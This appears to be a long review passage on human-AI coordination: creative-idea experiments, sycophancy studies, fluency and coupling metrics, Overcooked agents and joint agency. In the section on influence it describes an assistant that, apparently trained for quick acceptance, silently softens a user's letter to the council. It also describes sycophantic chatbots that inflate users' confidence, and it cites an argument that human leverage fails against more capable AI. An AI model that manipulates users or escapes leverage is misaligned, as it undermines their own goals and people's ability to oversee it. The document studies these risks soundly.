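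Four people who worked in innovation at a car manufacturer rated the ideas for originality and usefulness. A program measured diversity by how far each idea was from the average of the others in its group. Participants rated how much the idea felt like their own, from 1 to 7, and how much mental effort they had put in, from 0 to 100.

| Version | Quality | Diversity | Ownership | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
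| Model-led | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |
| Human-led, with questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |
| Human-led, with suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |

The model-led version had the highest average quality and the lowest diversity, and people felt less ownership than with the version that asked questions. Asking questions also raised quality significantly compared with having no AI. Maier and colleagues conclude that an AI can improve ideas without making them more alike if it leaves the person in charge.

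The case for questions is good but a little weaker than that. It isn't clear that the model-led ideas were better than the question-led ones, since a rough calculation from the averages and standard deviations gives p = 0.17. With questions, people's sense of ownership was still lower than with no AI (about p = 0.01 by the same method). Questions also required more work, so someone who just wants a usable idea may reasonably prefer the version that takes less effort.

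In a second experiment, 640 people suggested products that university students might buy for less than £40. This time everyone's first idea could be up to 15 words long. The model-led version and the version with questions improved quality by almost the same amount compared with no AI (d = 0.50 and 0.49). With questions, ideas were again more diverse and people felt more ownership of them.

Maier and colleagues also added a model-led version with several rounds, in which people chose from the AI's suggestions. Its ideas were not significantly less diverse than those from the version with questions. But its difference in ownership from the version with questions was much larger than that of the one-step model-led version (d = 1.33, compared with 0.49). Giving people more opportunities to choose didn't make the idea feel more like theirs, perhaps because they were choosing among the AI's ideas.

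### Does better prediction mean more power?

Loewith (2025), in *Mutual Prediction in Human-AI Coevolution*, argues that how well two parties, such as people and AI, predict each other helps determine whether they cooperate, compete or prey on each other, who holds power, and how stable the relationship is. People have generally predicted the animals, plants and tools they live with better than those could predict them. AI may be the first exception, if it comes to predict people's beliefs, feelings and plans better than people can predict its behavior.

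Loewith plots past, present and possible future relationships between people and AI. One axis shows how well people predict the AI, and the other shows how well the AI predicts people, from simple rules up to a speculative ability to read minds. The argument is a hypothesis about long-term development without experimental support, but the table-carrying robot shows the mechanism on a small scale. The robot could estimate how the person would respond to a disagreement, while the person didn't know it was testing them.

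Loewith's concern is about a lasting imbalance, not about influence as such, which is part of all coordination. When two tappers settle on a common tempo, their shares of influence add up to one, so an AI tapping with a person can reduce its own share only by increasing the person's. A dance leader predicts how the follower will respond to a push and acts on that prediction. Few followers would call that an abuse of power, and they can stop dancing, so the imbalance need not last.

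Predicting someone gives an AI power over them when it can act on the forecast and they can't easily refuse, retaliate or leave. Prediction alone doesn't give it this power, and influence doesn't require prediction, since a metronome sets the tempo without predicting anything. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), which gives more weight to power than to prediction, traces people's leverage over AI to what the AI needs from them and to the costs they can impose on it if bargaining fails. It argues that this leverage becomes insufficient as AI grows more capable, and that cooperation then lasts only while the AI remains sufficiently aligned with people.

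If so, making AI easier to predict would help but wouldn't be enough, because a person who can see exactly how an assistant will influence them still needs a way to stop it.

### Four tests for acceptable influence

Whether influence is acceptable seems to depend on four things: whose goal it serves, whether the AI discloses it, whether the person can resist it, and whether they endorse it afterwards. These apply, for example, when Ann, a shop owner, uses a writing assistant to write to the council about a planned cycle lane. She types one line, saying that the lane should be cancelled because it will remove her customers' parking. The assistant turns this into a full letter, adds two arguments, and asks the council to delay the lane rather than cancel it.

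**Whose goal does the change serve?** Ann wants to persuade the council, and a request for a delay may be more likely to succeed. If the assistant made the change for that reason, it was helping her. But if its developer trained it to produce drafts that people accept quickly, it may have chosen a milder request because users seldom object to one. The letter could be the same in either case, so Ann would need to know what the developer rewarded to tell the difference. Her own goals may also conflict, because she may want to say what she really thinks as well as to win.

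**Does the AI disclose it?** A "written by AI" label is probably not enough. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 801 people read a sycophantic or non-sycophantic reply and were told it came from either a person or an AI. The label made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. A note such as "I changed your request from cancelling the lane to delaying it" would be more useful, because Ann would know what to check.

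People may not believe even a specific explanation. When Nikolaidis and colleagues let their robot speak in 2018, it communicated its aims most effectively by telling people how to act, and people still trusted it. But when it explained why it was acting as it did, many doubted that it was telling the truth.

**Can the person resist it?** Ann can delete anything in the letter, but she has to notice the change and care enough to undo it. Maier and colleagues examined 20 of their model-led conversations and found that 90% of the participants had simply accepted the AI's version. Some of them may have liked it, so acceptance alone doesn't show that they couldn't resist. A better check would put a clearly bad change into some drafts and measure how often people reject it. The assistant could also make resistance easier by keeping Ann's own sentence next to its replacement.

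**Does the person endorse it afterwards?** This is the easiest test to pass for the wrong reasons, even though it sounds the most respectful. Influence that changes someone's judgement can also change how they see that influence. People who became surer that they were right in a quarrel also trusted the AI that had agreed with them. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

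It may help to change when developers ask people what they want. In a survey by Ibrahim and colleagues, 228 people said they wanted emotional support and validation much more from people close to them than from an AI. Yet most people in the separate experiment with three chatbots chose the sycophantic one. These were different people, so the results don't show anyone changing their mind, but what people want in advance may differ from what they choose after a pleasant conversation. Developers could ask Ann what she wants from the assistant before she starts, and again after the council has replied. They could also show her a letter she had developed from questions, so that she can compare it with the assistant's version.

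The tests work better together than separately. The table-carrying robot did well on goals and resistance but disclosed nothing until it could speak. A sycophantic chatbot does well on endorsement but poorly on disclosure. For Ann, the safer design is an assistant that first asks what she wants the council to do and why, and starts to draft only after she has answered. Maier and colleagues recommend beginning with questions for creative writing tools. The assistant could still steer her through its choice of questions, but at least the request in the letter would have come from her.

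All four tests cover only the person using the AI. When a chatbot persuades someone that they were right in a quarrel, the harm may fall on the other person, who wasn't consulted. Harm can also be spread across a group. If fifty shopkeepers use the same assistant to write to their council, each may understand its changes, be free to reject them and be pleased with the result, but the council may still receive fifty letters that make much the same case.

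## How can fluent coordination be measured?

A team's score may not show which partner is doing the coordinating. Musicians got almost the same harmony from three different AI accompanists, perhaps because they compensated for the weaker ones, and Overcooked players learned to keep out of the way of an agent that didn't step aside. Researchers have therefore tried to measure coordination more directly. They time how long partners wait, test whether one partner's actions depend on the other's, and ask people how acting together felt, but the results of these measures often conflict.

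### Waiting and overlap

In 2019 the roboticist Guy Hoffman analysed four measures of fluency, meaning how well partners' actions mesh in time. Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions*, describe and retest them:

- human idle time, the share of the task during which the person does nothing
- robot idle time, the same for the robot
- concurrent activity, the share during which both are acting
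- functional delay, the time between one partner finishing and the other starting, which is negative if the other starts early

Suppose a person and a robot take turns to assemble a bookcase in 60 seconds. The person works in seconds 0–20 and 30–50, and the robot in seconds 18–32 and 48–60. The person works for 40 seconds and is idle for 33% of the task. The robot works for 26 seconds and is idle for 57%. At each of the three handovers, one partner starts two seconds before the other stops, so both are active for 10% of the task. The delay at each handover is therefore −2 seconds, and the total delay is −6 seconds, or −10% of the task.

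The table compares this robot with one that does the same work but leaves a two-second gap at each handover.

| | Two-second overlaps | Two-second gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 60 s | 72 s |
| Human idle time | 33% | 44% |
| Robot idle time | 57% | 64% |
| Concurrent activity | 10% | 0% |
| Functional delay | −10% | +8% |

When partners strictly take turns, as here, functional delay equals the sum of the two idle times minus 100%, so the four measures contain less separate information than they seem to.

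Some of these measures are also easy to improve without helping anyone. If the first robot waved its arm whenever it had nothing to do, its idle time would fall from 57% to zero and concurrent activity would rise from 10% to 67%.

Hoffman compared the measures with what people thought of a team. Viewers watched a simulated person and robot taking turns to move objects, then rated how fluent the interaction seemed. According to Weiss and colleagues, the ratings were related to human idle time and functional delay, but not to robot idle time or concurrent activity. Oddly, the team seemed more fluent when the person was idle for longer, and Hoffman speculated that viewers saw the chance to rest as a benefit. (Weiss and colleagues contradict themselves on this point, because their summary says that earlier work found no effect of human idle time.)

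Weiss and colleagues then filmed a real person and robot to make sets of three videos that differed mainly in one measure. About 50 people watched each set and, after each video, rated eight statements from Hoffman's questionnaire. One statement was that the team "worked fluently together". The others covered the robot's trustworthiness, intelligence, cooperativeness and commitment, and how much each partner contributed.

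Most ratings hardly changed. The results for the statement about working fluently were nearly the reverse of Hoffman's. Ratings were higher when the robot was idle 44% of the time instead of 53%, and when concurrent activity was 49% instead of 28%. Human idle time and functional delay seemed to make no difference, although viewers found the robot slightly more cooperative when it didn't keep the person waiting.

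The evidence was clearest for concurrent activity, where the data were about 18 times as likely if the videos affected the ratings as if they didn't. But those videos also had less time when neither partner moved, so viewers may have been reacting to that. The other effects were weak, and a few weak effects would probably appear by chance among forty comparisons.

The viewers also never had to wait for the robot. A two-second delay may matter much more to someone holding up a shelf than to someone watching a video, so researchers should also ask the person who did the task.

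### Are the partners responding to each other?

Partners can avoid waiting without paying attention to each other, for example if both follow a practised routine. To find out whether they are responding to each other, researchers use measures of coupling, which relate one partner's timing to the other's. All of these measures can indicate coupling when the partners are only following the same beat.

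The synchronisation index from the joint tapping experiment is the simplest. For each tap, let φ be the point in one partner's cycle at which the other partner taps, written as an angle. Then

index = √[(average of cos φ)² + (average of sin φ)²]

A constant lag doesn't lower the index, even if one partner is always a quarter of a beat late.

Suppose Ann and Ben tap along with a steady 500 ms metronome but can't hear each other. If each person's taps vary around the beat with a standard deviation of 20 ms, the gap between their taps has a standard deviation of about 28 ms, and the index is about 0.94. If hearing each other let them reduce the gap's standard deviation to 20 ms, the index would rise only to 0.97, and most of that score would still come from the metronome.

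Researchers can check for this by creating shuffled pairs, which combine Ann's taps with those of someone from another session who followed the same metronome. These two people can't have influenced each other, so their index measures how much synchrony the beat produces by itself. Only synchrony above that level in real pairs is evidence of coupling.

Lagged cross-correlation, which showed that tappers adjust to each other's last interval, is less affected by a perfectly steady metronome, because the metronome doesn't make their intervals vary together. But a metronome with a changing tempo can produce a correlation by itself. If its intervals have a standard deviation of 20 ms, and Ann and Ben both copy them but each add 20 ms of independent variation, Ann's and Ben's intervals will have a correlation of 0.5 even if they can't hear each other.

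Experienced ensemble players may be able to hear such patterns. *Coupled-oscillator-humanizer revealed possible ensemble players' ability to discriminate cross-correlation structures* (2025) tested listeners with drum taps from two simulated players who adjusted to each other.

Granger causality, named after the economist Clive Granger, adds a direction. Researchers predict Ben's next interval from his own past, then check whether adding Ann's past improves the prediction:

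influence of Ann on Ben = ln(error variance without Ann's past / error variance with Ann's past)

The result is zero if Ann's past doesn't help. Researchers can then swap the two people to estimate Ben's influence on Ann.

Despite its name, this measure doesn't establish a cause. Suppose Ben can't hear Ann, the metronome's intervals vary unpredictably, and he copies each change one beat later than she does. Ann's last interval then already contains the change Ben is about to make. With the same numbers as before, including her past intervals in the prediction reduces the error variance from 800 to 600 ms², so her apparent influence is ln(800/600), or about 0.29.

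A shuffled pair would also score about 0.29 if both people had heard the same sequence of tempo changes. If they had heard different sequences, the shuffled score would be close to zero and the real pair would wrongly seem coupled. The people in a shuffled pair therefore need to have been in the same conditions, but not to have interacted with each other. That is difficult with improvised music, where no two sessions have the same tempo changes.

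*Rhythmic Structure Shapes Dyadic Self−Other Representations Through Interpersonal Action Coupling* (2026), a study of people drumming in pairs, directly compares real partners with "pseudo-partners". A real partner's variability helped explain a drummer's own variability even after the researchers accounted for a pseudo-partner. The coupling was strongest when both drummers played the same rhythm.

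Researchers can also remove the shared beat. In the task described in *Neural Oscillatory Dynamics in Joint Action* (2026), one partner follows a metronome at 100 beats a minute and the other follows one at 98.5. The two metronomes drift apart and realign about every 39 seconds. If seeing the partner's hand pulls someone away from their own metronome, a shared beat can't be the reason.

Measures of leadership need a baseline too. In *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) had pairs move a shared cursor to one of two buttons, and recorded which partner committed to a side first. In 17 of 22 pairs, the same person committed first in more than about 61% of the 60 trials. Woolford and Suzuki say this would happen by chance in only 5% of pairs, but the right figure is nearer 9% because either partner could be the one who goes first. Chance would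 therefore produce about two such pairs, still far fewer than 17.

However, a fast mover would often go first even if their partner ignored them. To rule this out, the researchers could also compare how quickly each person moves alone.

### Does each partner use what the other does?

Timing measures don't show whether one partner's work is useful to the other. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, tried to measure this in Overcooked. They describe each action by what must be true before a player can do it and what it makes true. Two actions by different players are interdependent when

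what the giver's action makes true ⊆ what the receiver's action requires

For example, one cook puts an onion on a counter, and the other can pick it up only because it is there. The interdependence is constructive if the onion ends up in a soup, the giver doesn't get it back in the same state, and the receiver hadn't already held it in that state. The last two conditions stop a team from scoring well by passing the same onion back and forth.

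Biswas and colleagues tested four agents that had trained with varied partners. One of these agents used fictitious co-play (FCP). They recruited 36 people, five of whom took part in a pilot. The teams played in Counter Circuit, where each cook can make soup alone, and Forced Coordination, where neither can. The table shows the agents' averages with human partners.

| Agent | Counter Circuit: score | Constructive interdependencies | Human offers ignored | Forced Coordination: score | Constructive interdependencies | Human offers ignored |
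|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76 | 1.9 | 70% | 57 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50 | 0.9 | 82% | 44 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41 | 1.4 | 81% | 61 | 12.1 | 41% |
| FCP | 23 | 1.0 | 98% | 35 | 7.1 | 37% |

The score correlated strongly with constructive interdependence in Forced Coordination (r = 0.81) but only weakly in Counter Circuit (r = 0.19). Biswas and colleagues conclude that score is a reasonable measure of cooperation only when the task requires it.

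This is right, but in Forced Coordination it follows almost entirely from how the task works. Each soup is worth 20 points, so the averages come to about four constructive interdependencies per soup. Every soup requires three onions and a dish to cross the counter, so a team can't raise its score without also raising its number of constructive interdependencies.

The Counter Circuit results are more informative. When the agents played with copies of themselves, COLE and HSP both scored 120, but COLE's teams had 10.2 constructive interdependencies and HSP's had 1.8. The agents also did badly with a scripted partner that kept putting onions on the counter for them. COLE ignored 89% of these offers and MEP 76%, while HSP and FCP ignored every offer and scored nothing.

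Working separately may suit both cooks, so low interdependence isn't always a fault. Some of the ignored "offers" may not have been offers, since a person might put an onion down just to free their hands. The measure also misses cooperation in which nothing changes hands, such as stepping aside or leaving a job to someone who is about to do it. Such cooperation often depends most on prediction.

Biswas and colleagues also rewarded three of the agents for constructive interdependence during training. The agents began to depend more on their partners and scored about as well as before, but the researchers haven't reported whether people work better with them.

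### Separating the person from the program

When a person coordinates badly with a virtual partner, either of them could be the cause, or they could be a poor match. In their 2025 talk, Van Kerrebroeck and two collaborators warned that studies often mix up the person's traits with the program's, and proposed a way to separate them. According to Sullivan's *Presentation at TMD 2025 Highlights New Framework for Studying Human-Virtual Partner Interaction*, researchers would systematically vary the type of model, both while people are playing with it and when analysing the data afterwards. They could then estimate which effects come from the person, the program, or the combination of the two. The team's case study compared pairs of people with pairs made up of a person and a model.

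The two-partner tapping rule shows why one program isn't enough. Take one person who corrects 0.2 of each asynchrony and another who corrects 0.8, and let each tap with two programs that do the same. With 20 ms of timing noise per beat, the standard deviations of their asynchronies would be:

| | Program corrects 0.2 | Program corrects 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Person corrects 0.2 | 25 ms | 20 ms |
| Person corrects 0.8 | 20 ms | 25 ms |

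Testing with only the first program would make the second person look better at keeping time, and testing with only the other program would make the first person look better. On average, the two people are equally good and so are the two programs, so all the differences come from how well each person and program match.

More realistic partners are harder to compare because they differ in many ways at once. *Coordination dynamics in singing with human and artificial partners* (2026) found that people coordinated in qualitatively different ways with the two kinds of partner. But the sample was small, and the artificial singer's video was an animated still image, which may have lacked the breathing and other small movements that help people anticipate a note. Researchers would have to add such features one at a time to find out which differences matter.

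### What coordination feels like

Joint agency is the feeling that "we", rather than "I" or "you", are producing an action. Loehr (2022) distinguishes two forms in *The sense of agency in joint action*. Two people moving a sofa may feel that they share control, while singers in a choir may feel they have become a single unit. Most laboratory studies have measured the first form by asking people to rate how shared or independent their control was.

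People feel more joint agency when both partners can adapt. In one experiment that Loehr describes, pairs produced a series of tones at a set pace. They reported more shared control when they took turns, so that each could adjust to the other, than when one person played all their tones first. Better coordination during turn-taking statistically explained the difference.

People also reported more shared control when their partner's timing was more predictable and when the pair performed more accurately. An AI could therefore increase this sense of shared control by keeping its timing predictable, even without a detailed model of the person.

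The feeling of joint agency reflects more than good timing. Loehr describes an experiment in which pairs kept time equally well with plain tones and with musical duets, but felt more integrated with their partner when playing the duets. In *Timing Markers of Interaction Quality During Semi-Hocket Singing* (2020), pairs of singers' sense of joint agency correlated only weakly with their measured timing errors.

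In another experiment, two people drew a figure together, with one joystick moving a dot horizontally and the other moving it vertically. On a 100-point scale, people rated their own control at 56, their partner's at 52 and their joint control at about 80, so the feeling of joint control wasn't the sum of the two individual feelings either. A questionnaire with only the question "How much control did you have?" would not have measured joint control.

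Partners' ratings of the same performance also barely correlate. One person can feel that "we" did something while the other feels dragged along. Researchers can ask both people in a human pair, but when one partner is an AI, they get only the person's rating.

Woolford and Suzuki found a similar split among human partners. Their 46 participants pressed virtual buttons alone, with another person and with a computer, while motorised devices let them feel the partner's pull. On a scale from −3 to +3, they rated their sense of agency at an average of 2.6 alone, −2.2 with the computer and 0.2 with another person. Hardly anyone felt neutral when working with another person, as some felt they had pressed the button intentionally and others felt they hadn't. The person who tended to lead usually felt more agency.

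The low rating for the computer doesn't show that people can't share control with a machine, because this computer picked a button at random, pulled the person towards it and never switched to another. Most human partners who did that would probably get a low rating too.

Because people's reports can be unreliable, some researchers use an indirect measure called intentional binding. People tend to judge the delay between an action and its effect as shorter when they feel they caused the effect. In Woolford and Suzuki's experiment, participants estimated the delay between pressing the button and hearing a tone. Their average estimates did not differ significantly whether they acted alone, with a person or with the computer, even though their ratings of agency were almost five points apart. Among people with human partners, those who felt more agency did judge the delay as shorter. Woolford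 and Suzuki suggest that the measure mainly reflects how predictable the movement and its effect are.

This makes recent results with robots harder to interpret. *When performing actions with robots, attribution of intentionality* (Navare, Ciardo and colleagues, 2024) found that people experienced joint agency with a humanoid robot when the experimenters presented it as an intentional agent, but not when they presented it as a mechanical object.

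A later study points more towards movement. Navare, Hobbelink and colleagues, in *Investigating the role of sensorimotor versus contextual cues* (2026), had a hidden person control the robot. Participants' time estimates and brain responses were similar for their own and the robot's actions, whether they believed a person was controlling it or that it was pre-programmed. The researchers suggest that human-like movement may be enough for joint agency, but they base this on finding no difference, and their measures may not have been sensitive enough to detect one. An exploratory analysis also suggested that people may disengage earlier from a robot than from a person.

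### A proposed set of tests

The tests below combine methods from the experiments on people and AI partners. No single experiment used all of them.

| Test | What to compare | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| New partner | The AI's results with familiar partners and with strangers | The AI relies on private conventions or on one partner's habits |
| The person suddenly changes | How long the team takes to recover | The AI ignores the person or holds on to an outdated forecast |
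| The AI suddenly changes | How soon the person notices and adjusts | The person has memorised a routine and can't tell when it no longer applies |
| Removal of the AI's adaptation | Results just before and just after | The AI gets credit for coordination that the person is doing |
| The person's forecast of the AI | The person's predictions and what the AI does next | Only the AI can predict its partner |
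| Afterwards, without the AI | The person's skill and preferences before and after | The AI improves the team's results but weakens the person's skill or steers what they want |

The new partners should include some people who try to cooperate, since an agent can get a good score with strangers by working alone. A scripted partner that keeps making the same offer is also useful, because researchers know what a helpful response would be.

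When something changes suddenly, recovery time is a more useful measure than the average score. An AI accompanist that takes eight bars to follow a change of key might still score well on average over a long song. Researchers should also check which partner moved, because if the singer gives up and returns to the old key, the harmony recovers even though the AI has learned nothing.

When researchers remove the AI's adaptation, they should keep the rest of its behaviour as similar as possible. In a tapping task, they could set the program's correction to zero without changing its tempo. If the person and the program had each been correcting 40% of every asynchrony, the variation in their asynchronies would rise by about 22%. But the person could compensate by correcting twice as much. The effect may therefore be brief and might not show up in an average over the whole session.

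This test is harder to run with a more complex AI. Replaying its part from an earlier session stops it from adapting, but the recording may contain responses to the earlier partner, as in the jazz duets. Researchers could compare the recording with a version of the AI that follows a simple, predictable plan.

Pausing the task to ask the person what the AI will do next, as suggested for Overcooked, would test the person's forecasts, but their accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline. If a kitchen robot fetches onions 60% of the time, someone who always answers "onions" will be right 60% of the time without understanding the robot. The questions should also cover moments when the robot does something less common, because wrong forecasts are most likely to cause a collision or leave a job undone then. Asking the AI to forecast the person's actions at the same moments would show which partner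 predicts the other better.

The last test needs a comparison group that spends the same time practising without the AI, since people may improve or change their minds anyway. Researchers could ask a pianist who has played with an AI to play with another person a week later, and someone who has used a writing assistant to write the next letter alone. As with the criteria for acceptable influence, approval afterwards isn't enough, so researchers should also record what people want before they use the AI. Afterwards, they can show people their earlier answers and ask the reasons for any changes.
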